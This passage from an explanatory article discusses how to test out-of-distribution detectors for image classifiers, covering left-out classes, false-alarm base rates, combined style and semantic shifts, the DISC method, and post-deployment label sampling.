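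These cases need different tests. For the Chinese sign, the tester checks whether the system flags it. For a rare European sign that the classifier can name, the tester measures accuracy and calibration, and more training data may fix a poor result. If the training data contain no examples of a particular European sign, the tester should use a test with left-out classes, even though the sign is inside the domain.

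Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers write requirements a tester can check, such as the highest acceptable false positive rate at a given true positive rate, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector". The requirement should also include the test condition, because the same detector can pass when tested on another dataset and fail on left-out classes.

The required detection and false-alarm rates should reflect how often foreign inputs occur. Suppose a detector must catch 95% of foreign images and may wrongly flag 5% of known ones. If 10 of 10,000 images are foreign, it will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real. That may be acceptable if each alarm makes a car slow down slightly, but not if it makes the car stop.

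Testing continues after the system goes into use. The safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, must include evidence that it will stay safe as its surroundings change. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor whether their original assumptions still hold, and to decide in advance what the system should do after an alarm and how they will correct the cause.

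### When several factors change at once

One objection to this procedure is that real shifts rarely change one factor at a time. The Indian scans came from different patients and cameras, and class and style are closely linked in ImageNet-21K. Its group with the largest semantic and style shifts has 38,703 images, but the group with the largest semantic shift and smallest style shift has only 898, and the group with the smallest semantic shift and largest style shift is empty.

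Long and colleagues leave groups with too few images out of the benchmark's averages. At the highest style level, almost all the images also have a large semantic shift, which makes them easier to detect. The averages therefore probably understate how much a change of style hinders detection in photographs.

The tester should therefore include the expected combination, but networks P and Q show why testing it alone is not enough. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with two levels each give 32 combinations. Testing only the ordinary condition, each factor alone, each pair and all five together reduces this to 17. Data for some combinations may also be impossible to collect, for example if a new disease appears only after the hospital has replaced its old scanners.

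Separate tests are also useful because a single score cannot identify the cause of an alarm. If blurred cats and clear deer all get a score of 0.8, a stream of images in which 10% are blurred cats will produce the same scores as one in which 10% are clear deer, although the first calls for cleaning the camera and the second for retraining the classifier. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that if a score gives the same value to different inputs often enough, there are always different shifts that produce the same scores. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, several detectors separated foreign images from ordinary ones, but their scores for different kinds of foreign image overlapped heavily. Its proposed method, DISC, combines several measurements taken while a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes noise from the image.

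### Shifts that nobody listed

A tester can only choose conditions that someone has thought of. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the images a system receives in use will vary in ways that the developer's chosen datasets do not cover, so they tuned each detector on some foreign datasets and tested it on others. For unrelated images, they tuned on three of 14 groups and tested on the other 11. For unseen diseases, they tuned on one disease and tested on the other three.

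Gutbrod and colleagues tuned their detectors on samples from every dataset in the near-foreign group. Their best detector also used foreign images to set each layer's weight. Its results measure how well it detects shifts the developer has already seen, and it might do worse on others. Band and colleagues had no shifted data available for tuning in their main results.

Holding back a condition until the final test makes the result more realistic, but that condition still comes from the tester's own list. The tester can avoid depending on a list by labelling a random sample of the predictions that the system accepts in use. If 300 such predictions are all right, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted predictions are wrong, whatever has changed since training. That figure holds only for the period the sample came from, so the tester has to keep collecting labels.
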